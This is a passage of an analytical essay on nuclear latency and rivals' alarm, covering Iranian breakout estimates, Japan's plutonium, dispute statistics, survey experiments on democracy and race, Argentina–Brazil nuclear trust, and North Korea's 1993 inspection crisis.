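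The usual definition can also make a country look further from a bomb than it is, because it assumes that a bomb needs uranium enriched to 90 percent. In *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, Lyman (2025) argues that the debate over the June 2025 strikes overlooked a simpler danger, which is that Iran's 60 percent uranium is already usable in a weapon. Holdren's figures support this. Replacing 90 percent uranium with the same mass of 60 percent uranium in a simple implosion design would cut the explosive yield from 10–15 kilotons to 2.5–4. Using about four times the mass would keep the yield at 10–15 kilotons, and the stock would be enough for four or five such bombs, each too heavy for a missile. If a rival fears a bomb carried by an aircraft or a truck, the relevant breakout time may already be zero.

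The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had judged it more likely to use secret ones. The Congressional Research Service therefore concludes that the estimate did not fully measure Iran's potential. This omission matters more as the stock of 60 percent enriched uranium grows. Goldston calculates that a single group of 175 of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges, starting from that stock, could make material for one bomb every 25 days. Such a group would fit in a far smaller building than the halls at Natanz. The IAEA has been unable to track Iran's centrifuge manufacture since February 2021, but neither the agency nor the US government has publicly described evidence that Iran makes fissile material in secret.

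Breakout time does not measure intent. When IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, they do not judge whether it intends to use any of them. Others are quicker to infer intent from the numbers. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) claimed that Iran's weaponization program was steadily advancing out of inspectors' sight. With the same published stockpile figures available, a public US intelligence assessment that year stated that Iran was not building a weapon and that its leader had not reauthorized the weapons program suspended in 2003.

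Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment shows that even a dramatic technical step can be ambiguous. It came just after sabotage at Natanz, and SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021) describes it as a largely improvised political gesture with no immediate benefit to a weapons program. Within days Iran had cut the number of centrifuges enriching to that level. It may have wanted something to trade, and in March 2026 its foreign minister said Iran had offered to dilute the material. By then, though, Iran had accumulated enough for about ten bombs, and a rival could fear what a later government might do with that stockpile even without believing it began as a weapons project.

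Breakout time is still used because it helps negotiators. A State Department official described it to the Congressional Research Service as a way "to help quantify" American goals. Negotiators can compare a limit on centrifuges with a limit on kilograms of enriched uranium by calculating how many months each adds, which they could not do with a judgement about intentions. Problems arise when the public takes a figure devised for bargaining over declared plants as a measure of how close a country is to the bomb.

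### Japan's plutonium

Judged by the technical measure alone, Japan would be among the most alarming countries in the world. Friess and colleagues report that it owned 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2023, of which 35.8 tonnes were held in France and Britain and 8.7 tonnes were in Japan. At 8 kilograms each, the plutonium in Japan comes to more than 1,000 significant quantities, about a hundred times what Iran had in its 60 percent enriched uranium. Plutonium from power reactors is less convenient for weapon designers than the military kind, but Friess and colleagues state that it is usable even in a first-generation design. Because it needs no enrichment, Japan's breakout time by the ordinary definition is zero.

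Japan's fuel cycle also fails the economic test that makes people suspicious of Iran's. Japan began building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993, with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. The plant has been delayed repeatedly, and Pochon doubts that it will ever run. He also judges that today's uranium prices do not justify the cost of reprocessing. Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that uses the standard separation process, which weapons programs developed. However, the IAEA monitors the program stringently, and the plant is designed to mix uranium into the plutonium before converting it to oxide, so pure plutonium does not have to be transported. Nobody has bombed or sanctioned Japan over its plutonium, even though its neighbours can also calculate how many bombs it could make.

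Comparing Iran and Japan shows that a rival's alarm depends on something besides the amount of usable material. Rivals may react to changes in a program more than to its size. Iran's breakout time fell from a year to a week in a few years, while Japan has long held large stocks without making a bomb, and a steady record is some evidence about q. This explanation would preserve part of the technical account, but it relies on history and expectation, which counts of centrifuges or kilograms don't measure. Iran and Japan also differ in their enemies, their protectors and their record with inspectors, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences explains how rivals react.

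## Whether latency by itself brings conflict

Political scientists have compared many countries statistically to test whether latent states get into more conflicts than comparable states without enrichment or reprocessing plants. This helps separate the effect of the plants from other differences between countries, such as those between Iran and Japan. Most of these studies count militarized disputes recorded by the Correlates of War, an academic project. These disputes are threats, displays or uses of force between states, and they range from armed threats that come to nothing to invasions.

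### Four studies of disputes

Fuhrmann and Tkach examined the question in 2015 with their own list of latent states. Their unit of analysis is the directed dyad-year, meaning one possible challenger and one possible target in one year. Iraq and Iran in 1985 therefore make two observations, one with each country as the possible challenger. The data cover 1945 to 2000. A target counts as latent if it has no nuclear weapons and runs at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant, however small. The controls, which they took from an earlier study of nuclear-armed states, include each side's regime type and military strength, the distance between the two, and whether they are allies or established rivals.

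With the other factors at their average values, a latent target was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute. The result held when Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for active pursuit of a bomb. Latent states were also 77 percent more likely than other states to start a dispute, but that difference was no longer statistically significant with the same control. Fuhrmann and Tkach treated these findings as preliminary evidence of a correlation and left open whether latency was the cause.

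Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used a different research design that covered bargaining as well as military conflict, and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Counting only violent disputes, they found that latent states were no safer than others. Latent states were more likely to face American economic sanctions and to start disputes, but no more likely to get their way when they made demands. Mehta and Whitlark applied this to the 2015 nuclear deal, which had left Iran with its enrichment plants. They expected latency to do Iran more harm than good, and argued that critics of the deal therefore had less reason to fear a stronger Iran. Iran has since suffered renewed sanctions and air attack, as they would have predicted. The United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, while Iran was still within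 the deal's limits, but Iran had gone far beyond those limits by the time of the air attacks.

A 2023 study tested whether it matters if a hawk or a dove leads the latent state. Its data run to 2004 and record, for each country in each year, whether the country started a dispute and whether another country started one against it. The controls include wealth, regime type, safeguards, secrecy, and whether the country has a rival with latency or nuclear weapons. Latent states started more disputes under both hawks and doves. Latency had no significant effect on the chance that other countries would start disputes with them.

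A 2024 study returned to directed pairs of states between 1945 and 2000 and found that latent states started more disputes and faced fewer. For a typical pair, latency raised the predicted chance that a state would start a dispute in a given year from about 1.5 in 10,000 to 2.1 in 10,000. The study traces this increase to personalist dictatorships, in which no institution can overrule the leader. A dictator who thinks that latency shields him from retaliation may take more risks, and nobody around him is likely to object. Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 may be an example.

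The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall increase. The study scores regimes from 0 to 1 using eight yes-or-no questions about the leader's power. Latency makes a statistically significant difference only above a score of about 0.66, and only at the looser 10 percent level. In one of the study's checks, the result narrowly missed even that level.

| Study | Do others start disputes with latent states? | Do latent states start disputes? |
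|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Less often, by nearly 40% | More often, but not after controlling for pursuit of a bomb |
| Mehta and Whitlark | No difference (violent disputes only) | More often |
| 2023 study of hawks and doves | No difference | More often |
| 2024 study of personalist rule | Less often | More often, chiefly personalist dictatorships |

### Why the results differ

One obvious difference is the kind of dispute the researchers count. Mehta and Whitlark find no difference in violent disputes, but these are rarer than disputes of all kinds, which makes a real effect harder to detect, so their finding does not prove that latency has no deterrent value. Still, the contrast fits poorly with the theory in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that latency deters grave threats and not minor incidents. The evidence for deterrence comes from data that include minor incidents,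 and a test limited to violent disputes does not find the effect.

Fuhrmann's later work partly addresses this problem. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) examines what follows the onset of latency, including fatal disputes and international crises. It uses a design-based approach, which relies more on choosing a suitable comparison group than on adding controls to a regression. Fuhrmann is the leading advocate of latent deterrence, but *Influence Without Arms*, the book that contains this chapter, concludes that latency triggers conflict and arms races as well as strengthening deterrence and bringing influence.

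Another reason for the disagreement may be the unit of analysis. In a world of 150 states, each latent state appears as a possible target in 149 observations every year. This makes the dataset very large, but only 31 countries have ever been latent, and all the observations for one target in one year depend on the same plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for the similarity between observations of the same pair over time, but not between different pairs that share a target, which probably makes their estimate look more precise than it is. The 2023 study grouped its observations by country and found no significant effect on who becomes a target. However, country-year data don't show whether the other side is a distant country or a hostile neighbour.

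Fuhrmann and Tkach's result on starting disputes also depends on whether the model controls for a bomb program, and researchers can defend either choice. A government that wants to dominate its region may build both enrichment plants and a bomb program, and a model without the control may attribute to the plants disputes that the government's ambition caused. But if working plants tempt a government to start a bomb program, adding the control removes part of latency's effect from the estimate. The 2024 study includes the control and still finds that latent states start more disputes, but it also adjusts for trade and for each pair's past disputes.

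The 2023 study controls for safeguards and secrecy, but only a state with plants can put them under inspection or hide them. The remaining effect of latency is therefore the effect of having plants that are in the open but uninspected. This does not describe Japan, whose plants the IAEA inspects, or Iran when it was enriching in secret.

All four studies treat latency as a yes-or-no variable in their main tests of disputes. A laboratory that has separated a few grams of plutonium then counts the same as an industrial enrichment plant, and about 40 percent of the facilities in the Fuhrmann and Tkach data are laboratories. If the effects of latency rise and then fall as a program advances, a single average will hide that pattern. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues for such a pattern in bargaining. A state that threatens to build a bomb to win concessions from Washington does best with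 a moderate amount of latency, because too little makes its threat hard to believe and too much makes its promise to stop hard to believe.

*Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) separates plants by size and secrecy and examines cooperation instead of conflict. It uses event data, dated records of what one government said or did to another, to count friendly American approaches to latent states. The United States made more of these approaches to states that ran laboratory-scale plants openly, and fewer to states that tried to keep laboratory-scale or pilot-scale plants secret.

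Washington's friendly approaches may reflect worry rather than ease. Mattiacci and colleagues suggest that they may serve to talk a state out of going further. States on good terms with Washington may also be the most willing to build in the open. Either way, these results fit with the higher rate of American sanctions, since a government can reward one latent state and punish another in pursuit of the same policy. But the United States has opposed the spread of fuel-making even among its friends, so neither its sanctions nor its overtures are a good measure of how a latent state's regional rivals feel.

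### Which states become latent

The deeper problem is that governments choose whether to build these plants, and states that expect trouble have more reason to do so. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists weapons programs that followed major threats. Mao pushed for the bomb after the 1954–55 Taiwan Strait crisis with the United States. India's prime minister reluctantly approved work on nuclear explosives after the 1962 border war with China and the first Chinese test. South Korea started its program after repeated provocations from the North, including an attempt to kill the South Korean president. Iran turned toward a military program during its war with Iraq.

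If threatened states are more likely to become latent, they will tend to have more disputes whether or not their plants provoke anyone. This bias would make latency look more dangerous than it is, and would make Fuhrmann and Tkach's finding of fewer disputes more impressive. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because states may build plants when a threat is at its worst, and threats often fade. Disputes would then fall after the plants opened even if the plants deterred nobody.

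The 2024 study compares each pair of states with itself over time to address this, and still finds that other states start fewer disputes with a state once it is latent. This method controls for permanent differences, such as geography, but not for a threat that peaked while the plants were being built and later faded. It also excludes pairs that never had a dispute, because their number of disputes never changes.

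The study also finds that personalist dictatorships are more likely to become latent. For an average state, the predicted probability rises from about 5 percent to about 10 percent under personalist rule. Since such regimes start more fights anyway, part of the apparent link between latency and aggression may come from which regimes build the plants. This explanation is harder to dismiss because the link between personalist rule and latency holds when the study compares countries with themselves over time, while the effects of wealth and population do not.

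Wealthy states with powerful allies build plants too. The models generally control for whether the two states in a pair are allies, but that control would miss the effect of an alliance with a third state. A Soviet decision to leave Japan alone, for example, could owe more to Japan's alliance with the United States than to Japanese reprocessing.

The usual measure counts a state as latent only once a plant runs, but attackers prefer to strike before a nuclear site is operating, when there is less radioactive material to scatter. If a rival destroys a program during construction, the data may therefore record an attack on a state that was not latent. States also leave the latent group when they give up their plants or build a bomb. Those that stay longest, like Japan, neither armed nor lost their programs. They add decades of peaceful years to the average, while a program that ended badly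 may add only a few.

The data in the 2015 and 2024 studies end in 2000, and those in the 2023 study end in 2004, so none of them includes the Israeli strike on Syria in 2007 or the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Adding these few cases would barely change an average over tens of thousands of country pairs, but it would strongly affect any estimate of preventive strikes. Such strikes are so rare that a regression on all disputes provides almost no information about them.

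Most disputes have nothing to do with nuclear plants. If two neighbours exchange fire over a border they have contested for a century, and one of them runs a small reprocessing plant, the data record a dispute involving a latent state. Fuhrmann and Tkach's estimate therefore measures how latency affects a country's relations in general, not only whether other countries feel threatened by its plants.

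### From an average to a particular rival

The 40 percent reduction in disputes, if it is real, is compatible with rivals being more alarmed than before but less willing to act. If latency deters, it does so because other governments worry about what the state might build, and the worry makes them careful. Dispute counts measure only the net effect of changes in the strike condition, where latency may raise q, the rival's estimate of the chance of a bomb, while making an attack less likely to succeed or more likely to backfire.

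An average can also hide opposite effects. Suppose 20 latent states were equally likely to face disputes before they built their plants. Latency then halves the risk for 18 of them and raises it by half for the other two. The average risk falls to (18 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5) / 20 = 0.6 of what it was, a drop of 40 percent. Even a perfect estimate of this average could mislead the two governments whose plants had put them in more danger.

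Fuhrmann has more recently accepted that latency has these mixed effects and tried to explain when each occurs. In a talk summarized in SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), he drew on 20 case studies to support the restraint condition in his theory, which holds that latent states that hold back from a weapons program tend to win more favourable policies from their adversaries, while states that pursue the bomb face entrenched opposition and sometimes preventive strikes. This is plausible, but restraint is partly a judgement that rivals make. A rival that already distrusts a state may interpret the same plants and declarations that others accept as peaceful as a weapons program in waiting. Researchers who classify programs afterwards also know how each one turned out, which rivals at the time did not.

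The statistics count against the view that owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant is enough to bring on an attack. None of the four studies finds that latent states in general become targets of more disputes. All four find, in some form, that latent states start more disputes, which gives a neighbour some reason to worry about how a latent state will behave, whether or not it builds a bomb. How much reason depends on the pair of states. The 1.5 in 10,000 in the 2024 study is for an average pair, and most pairs have little to fight about. The risk between Israel and Iran is far higher to begin with, so an Israeli official can learn very little about Iran from the fact that nobody has threatened the Netherlands over its centrifuges.

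## Enmity, regime type and identity

Israeli officials fear Iranian centrifuges and ignore Dutch ones, and the usual explanation is that Iran is an enemy, which can mean three things. Two states may have fought each other, so a bomb would affect an existing conflict. One of them may be a dictatorship whose ruler nobody at home can restrain. Or a government may see the other country as alien, with aims it doesn't share and assurances it doesn't believe. These explanations often predict the same reaction, but their predictions differ for a friendly dictatorship, a hostile democracy, or a disliked country that has never fought the state judging its program.

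The best-known statement about identity comes from the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who wrote in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. In his view, a weapon's meaning depends on the relationship between the states concerned, and Americans have come to see the British as friends and North Koreans as enemies, and to be seen the same way by them. The comparison shows that the number of weapons alone doesn't explain the threat. It can't show that identity does, because Britain is also a democracy and an ally that last fought the United States in 1815, while North Korea is a dictatorship that fought it from 1950 to 1953.

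Iran is a closer comparison because it has been autocratic throughout. In 1977, under the Shah, Israel approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Less than fifty years later, Israel was bombing Iran's own sites. The 1979 revolution replaced one autocracy with another, but the new rulers refused to recognize Israel and armed its enemies. Regime type alone cannot explain this reversal. Iran's nuclear capability also changed, since under the Shah it was building large power reactors but had no enrichment plant beyond laboratory scale.

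### Attacks and serious plans since 1941

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) tests these ideas on more than a few famous pairs of states. It covers all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A state counted as seriously considering an attack if a leader authorized a strike that never happened, if its government asked another state to help with one, or if its leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for one in private. Including these cases captures alarm that never led to a strike.

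Attacks and plans to attack were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged. The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), and a positive coefficient means a higher risk. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same figures. That rules out a slip in the calculation, but not a mistake in choosing or coding the cases.

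Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, argue that past fighting makes a rival fear that the state with the nuclear program would use a bomb to settle the same disputes. In the strike condition, this is mostly a claim about Δ, the loss the rival expects if the program produces a bomb.

But some of the correlation may have little to do with fear of nuclear programs. Most of the attacks in the data took place during existing wars, when states bomb many valuable buildings. Iraq's raids on the unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s, for instance, were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Plans made in peacetime are better evidence of alarm, and most also involved old enemies. India considered striking Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and the United States considered striking China in the early 1960s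 and North Korea in 1994. One exception is the Soviet Union, which had never fought South Africa but in the 1970s asked Washington to help attack a South African nuclear plant.

Fuhrmann contrasts Israel's treatment of Iraq with its treatment of Algeria. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor that an Iraqi bomb would have meant another Holocaust. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons, and it was among the last countries to consider normal relations with Israel. But Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, and Fuhrmann argues that this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. The contrast helps separate the effect of fighting from that of hostility alone, but imperfectly. Algeria sent troops and aircraft to Egypt for the 1973 war. It is also farther from Israel than Iraq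 is, and it never ran an enrichment or reprocessing plant beyond laboratory scale, so Israel had less to fear on technical grounds too.

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps used the same reasoning to forecast that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of overt war with it. They added that a raid could still happen. No open attack came for 13 years. By the time Israel struck in June 2025, it had exchanged direct fire with Iran twice, in April and October 2024, so the attack did follow violence between them. But that violence was very recent, and it grew out of decades in which Iran had backed armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. Measuring enmity only by direct fighting between two states therefore detects it late.

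The evidence on dictatorship looks stronger at first. Fuhrmann observes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all considered or built a bomb. The proposed reason is that legislatures and courts restrain elected leaders, while an autocrat can threaten or use a bomb on his own judgment. American officials have reasoned this way. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, thought Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behavior made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous. President George W. Bush objected to an Iranian bomb partly because Iran's government was not transparent. Fuhrmann and Kreps think such fears tend to be overblown, but even mistaken fears can lead to an attack.

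But Australia, Britain and France were also American allies, and few states that might have wanted to bomb them could have done so. Plans that governments did not carry out are more revealing. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. Israel and India were both democracies, and each had already fought the state considering the attack. Being democracies apparently did little to make them seem less threatening to their enemies. An enemy may still cause more alarm if it is an autocracy, especially among democracies.

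The 2010 study also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation appeared to deter states. Individual cases don't fit this finding well. Fuhrmann's chapter reports that India dropped its plan partly because it expected condemnation, and that Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he foresaw "severe blowback". The size of the threat may determine whether a government considers a strike, while fear of retaliation and condemnation matters mainly when it decides whether to go ahead. If so, a statistical test that treats both plans and attacks as signs of alarm will tend to understate how much those fears deter attacks.

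### The same bomb in a democracy and a dictatorship

Dictatorships and democracies differ in wealth, alliances and much else, which makes the effect of regime type hard to isolate. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) addresses this with survey experiments in opinion polls in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about an invented country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, had unclear motives and had refused all requests to stop its nuclear program. The experiments randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an ally and how much it traded with the respondent's own country. Respondents then said whether they would support a military attack on its nuclear sites.

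Describing the country as a democracy cut support for an attack by 11.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 5.9 to 17.0). Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and thought attacking it was more immoral. Their expectations about the strike's cost or chance of failure explained little of the difference. In the strike condition, this description lowered Δ and left s and the material part of c roughly unchanged. Moral reluctance has no obvious place in the formula, unless c includes moral objections as well as material costs.

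Participants in the experiment are told that the country will have a bomb within six months, which fixes q, the chance that the program ends in a bomb, close to 1. The experiment therefore does not test how people judge a civilian program. People might also be more suspicious of a dictator's power-station fuel plant than a democracy's, but this design could not detect that.

Later work found the same pattern in other countries. The data in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* show effects in the same direction in Brazil and Germany, with about 3,000 respondents in each country and estimates more than four times their standard errors. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports that people in China are also less willing to use force against democracies.

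### Does "democracy" mean "white"?

A respondent who reads the word "democracy" may infer other things about the country. When Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey repeated the experiment and asked people to guess the country's other traits, those who had read about a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, Christian, mostly white and allied to the United States. The experiments may therefore have measured the effect of identity rather than regime type. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that this is largely what happened, and that the omitted factor is race.

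Their test depends on splitting the effect of democracy in two. Let α be the amount by which the word "democracy" raises the belief that a country is mostly white, β the change in support for an attack that this belief causes, and γ the effect of democracy by every other route. Then

total effect = α × β + γ

If respondents are told the country's race, the word "democracy" can no longer change their beliefs about its race, so α is zero and only γ remains. If race explains the result, most of the effect should then disappear.

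In the first survey, of 1,626 American adults, a third learned only the country's regime type, and the rest also read that its population was predominantly white or predominantly non-white. Without racial information, describing the country as a democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 on a five-point scale. The effect was again 0.31 for a white country, but 0.19 for a non-white one, too small to distinguish from zero. Rathbun and colleagues also divided respondents by ethnocentrism, the sense that one's own culture is superior. Among the more ethnocentric half, democracy lowered support by 0.52, and describing the country as non-white eliminated that effect. Among the less ethnocentric half, democracy made almost no difference. A second survey, of 2,659 people, found effects in both halves, and describing the population as non-white cut the overall effect by 45 percent.

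In a reply, *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalyzed the same data. They first ran the comparison that Rathbun and colleagues had preregistered but not reported, between everyone who received racial information and everyone who did not. The effect of democracy was 0.31 without racial information and 0.25 with it, a 19 percent drop that could easily be due to chance. The country's race also had no significant effect of its own on support for an attack.

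They also found a flaw in how Rathbun and colleagues interpret the result for white countries. The 2024 article treats the unchanged effect of democracy, 0.31, as support for its theory, since readers already assume that democracies are white. But on that theory readers also assume that dictatorships are not white. Telling them that both are white should therefore remove the racial difference and shrink the effect of democracy, yet the effect stayed the same.

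There is also little evidence that people assume democracies are majority white. When asked directly, 16 percent of those who read about a democracy guessed that it was probably majority white, compared with 6 percent of those who read about a non-democracy. When people described the invented country in their own words, Tomz and Weeks found that none mentioned skin color.

Tomz and Weeks are more convincing in arguing that race does not explain the effect of democracy, but it is less clear that race is irrelevant. In the larger survey, the effect was smaller for non-white countries, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The smaller survey found no significant difference, but it may have been too small to detect one. Race might weaken the preference for democracies among some people without being the source of it. However, when Tomz and Weeks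 used a different measure of ethnocentrism, they could not reproduce the contrast between more and less ethnocentric respondents.

Race is only one way a country can seem alien. An earlier survey experiment by Johns and Davies found people more willing to use force against an Islamic country than a Christian one. Rathbun and colleagues told everyone that the invented country was predominantly Christian, to keep religion from affecting the racial comparison, so the dispute over their data cannot settle whether religious identity also affects support for using force.

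### From voters to governments

These experiments measure what citizens say about a hypothetical country, whereas small groups of officials decide on strikes, usually in secret. Israel did not ask its voters before bombing Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007. The public can influence such a decision only if leaders consider how it will react afterwards, which they probably do to some extent. Rathbun and colleagues cite experiments, including those in Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo's *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2019), as evidence that elites in democracies respond to what the public wants.

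The polls are better evidence of which arguments for an attack would appeal to the public than of why officials themselves become alarmed. Respondents read a paragraph about an unnamed country, whereas officials know which country they are judging and have decades of files on it. If, as the Chinese result suggests, citizens of an autocracy share the reluctance to attack democracies, that reluctance may reflect how people judge foreign countries in general, and it doesn't require an elected government. It is unclear whether Chinese leaders feel bound by it.

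The experiments also hold relations between states fixed. A respondent reads that a country is or is not an ally and answers a minute later. Testing whether alarm falls as enmity declines requires following a pair of states over years.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had long been rivals for leadership in South America. They had not fought each other since 1852, but their armed forces still prepared for war with each other. In the 1970s they quarrelled over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River upstream of Argentina. Both had military governments for much of the decade, and both rejected the NPT as unfair to states without the bomb.

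Argentina was ahead of its rival Brazil in nuclear technology, having opened Latin America's first nuclear power station in 1974. A year later West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology that could give it both routes to fissile material. The United States tried hardest to stop the sale. Argentina sided with Brazil against American pressure because it wanted to keep the same freedom to acquire nuclear technology.

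Because the German enrichment method worked poorly and the imported plants were under safeguards, Brazil's armed forces began a secret "parallel program" outside inspection in the late 1970s. The navy developed centrifuges, while the army and air force pursued other routes. The air force also drilled a deep shaft at its Cachimbo base in the Amazon, which looked very much like preparation for a nuclear test. Argentina was building its own secret plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia to enrich uranium by forcing gas through porous barriers.

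On technical grounds, Argentina and Brazil were giving each other more reason for alarm, but their relations improved. In October 1979 they and Paraguay settled the dispute over the dam. In May 1980 President João Figueiredo of Brazil went to Buenos Aires, the first visit by a Brazilian president in over forty years, and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. He and his Argentine counterpart were both generals running dictatorships, so democracy did not start the thaw. During the Falklands War of 1982, Brazil represented Argentina's interests in London.

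In November 1983 Argentina's outgoing military government announced that it could enrich uranium. President Reynaldo Bignone had told Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, beforehand, and Figueiredo replied with congratulations. The announcement gave Brazil's officers a new argument for funding their own nuclear work, but it did not cause a crisis. When Brazil announced in September 1987 that its navy had mastered uranium enrichment with centrifuges, President José Sarney likewise told his Argentine counterpart, Raúl Alfonsín, in advance.

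A state with hostile plans could easily give advance notice, but it would be more reluctant to open its plants. In July 1987, Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, which had been secret four years earlier. The following April, Sarney received Alfonsín at the Brazilian navy's enrichment site at Aramar. A president on a tour cannot measure uranium or search for a hidden plant, but experts came too, and a government planning to surprise its neighbour would not have wanted them there.

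Formal inspection came last. Alfonsín had suggested mutual inspections when he met Sarney in 1985, but Brazil, whose armed forces still guarded their program, would not agree. Fernando Collor, who became Brazil's president in 1990, publicly closed the Cachimbo shaft that year. In July 1991 he and President Carlos Menem of Argentina set up a joint agency, ABACC, under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. An agreement that December brought in the IAEA. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

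Argentina and Brazil therefore became friends more than a decade before inspections began, and their friendship grew while both were adding enrichment capacity that no inspector had seen. This is fairly good evidence that better relations can lower alarm even when the technology alone would raise it. The evidence is limited because the two countries competed for prestige more than they feared attack, and neither is known to have planned a strike on the other, so there was only modest alarm to overcome. It is also limited because they were united by resentment of the countries that withheld technology from both, which Israel and Iran, for example, have never been.

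Brazil and Argentina had two reasons to want inspectors even if they already trusted each other. First, both wanted foreign technology and credit, and in 1990 Germany began to require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities before it would sell nuclear goods. Second, they faced Fearon's commitment problem. Sarney could vouch for his own intentions but not for those of a later president or a restless general. Inspectors who stay on after an election make it easier to trust the next government as well. Brazil has since opened a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, and Argentine inspectors are among those who check it.

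## Secret plants and their discovery

The discovery of a hidden plant has often turned vague worry into a crisis, because a government that learns of one secret has to reconsider what it thought it knew about the program. But Brazil and Argentina each hid enrichment work for years, and neither treated the other's disclosure as a crisis.

Because the NPT permits enrichment and reprocessing under inspection, a government with only civilian aims usually loses little by declaring a plant, while one that wants a bomb loses a lot. Concealment is therefore evidence about purpose, and its strength depends on how often innocent governments hide things too. Suppose a rival puts q, the chance that a program will end in a bomb, at 0.2. It believes that governments heading for a bomb hide a plant 80 percent of the time and that others do so 10 percent of the time. When it finds a hidden plant, it should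 raise q to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

A state may also hide a peaceful plant because it fears bombing or a cutoff of foreign supplies. If innocent states with these fears hide plants half the time, the same discovery raises q only to 0.29, below the one third at which a strike became tempting in the earlier example of the strike condition.

A secret plant also makes any estimate of breakout time unreliable. Once a rival has found one undeclared plant, it can treat the declared figures only as a minimum, and it cannot tell how much higher the true figures are. The rival may also get no warning of a bomb before a test, because the state could make its fissile material at an unknown site.

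### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month, North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and sites, including a nearly finished reprocessing plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium there once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

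Inspectors took samples to check North Korea's account. Reprocessing yields plutonium and waste whose isotopes should match, but Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared what the inspectors found to two gloves that did not make a pair. In his briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), he explained that the waste pointed to plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste it had not shown. The samples also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed several times instead of once. Inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams, roughly a laboratory quantity, or kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb.

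The agency looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but Blix estimated that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American intelligence had spotted two likely storage sites at Yongbyon, and the agency obtained satellite pictures of them. Agency officials had visited a building at one site in September 1992, and it had looked to them like a single-storey military store. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, North Korea had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

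North Korea insisted that both sites were military and refused to allow sampling. After months of asking for an informal visit, the agency formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, its first such request for an undeclared site. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, eleven months after the country's first declaration, and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council urged North Korea to reconsider, by a vote of 13 to 0 with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations account. WISE International noted that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

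The mismatch might have had an innocent explanation. In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea attributed part of it to solution from a 1975 experiment, which its scientists had poured into the waste tank, and suggested that the agency had miscalculated. Blix acknowledged that errors in first declarations are common and that closer investigation usually clears them up. Samples from the two sites could have tested North Korea's account, so its refusal to allow them did more damage than the original mismatch. Time's *Bomb Brigades* linked the agency's firmness to its failure to detect a secret weapons program in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

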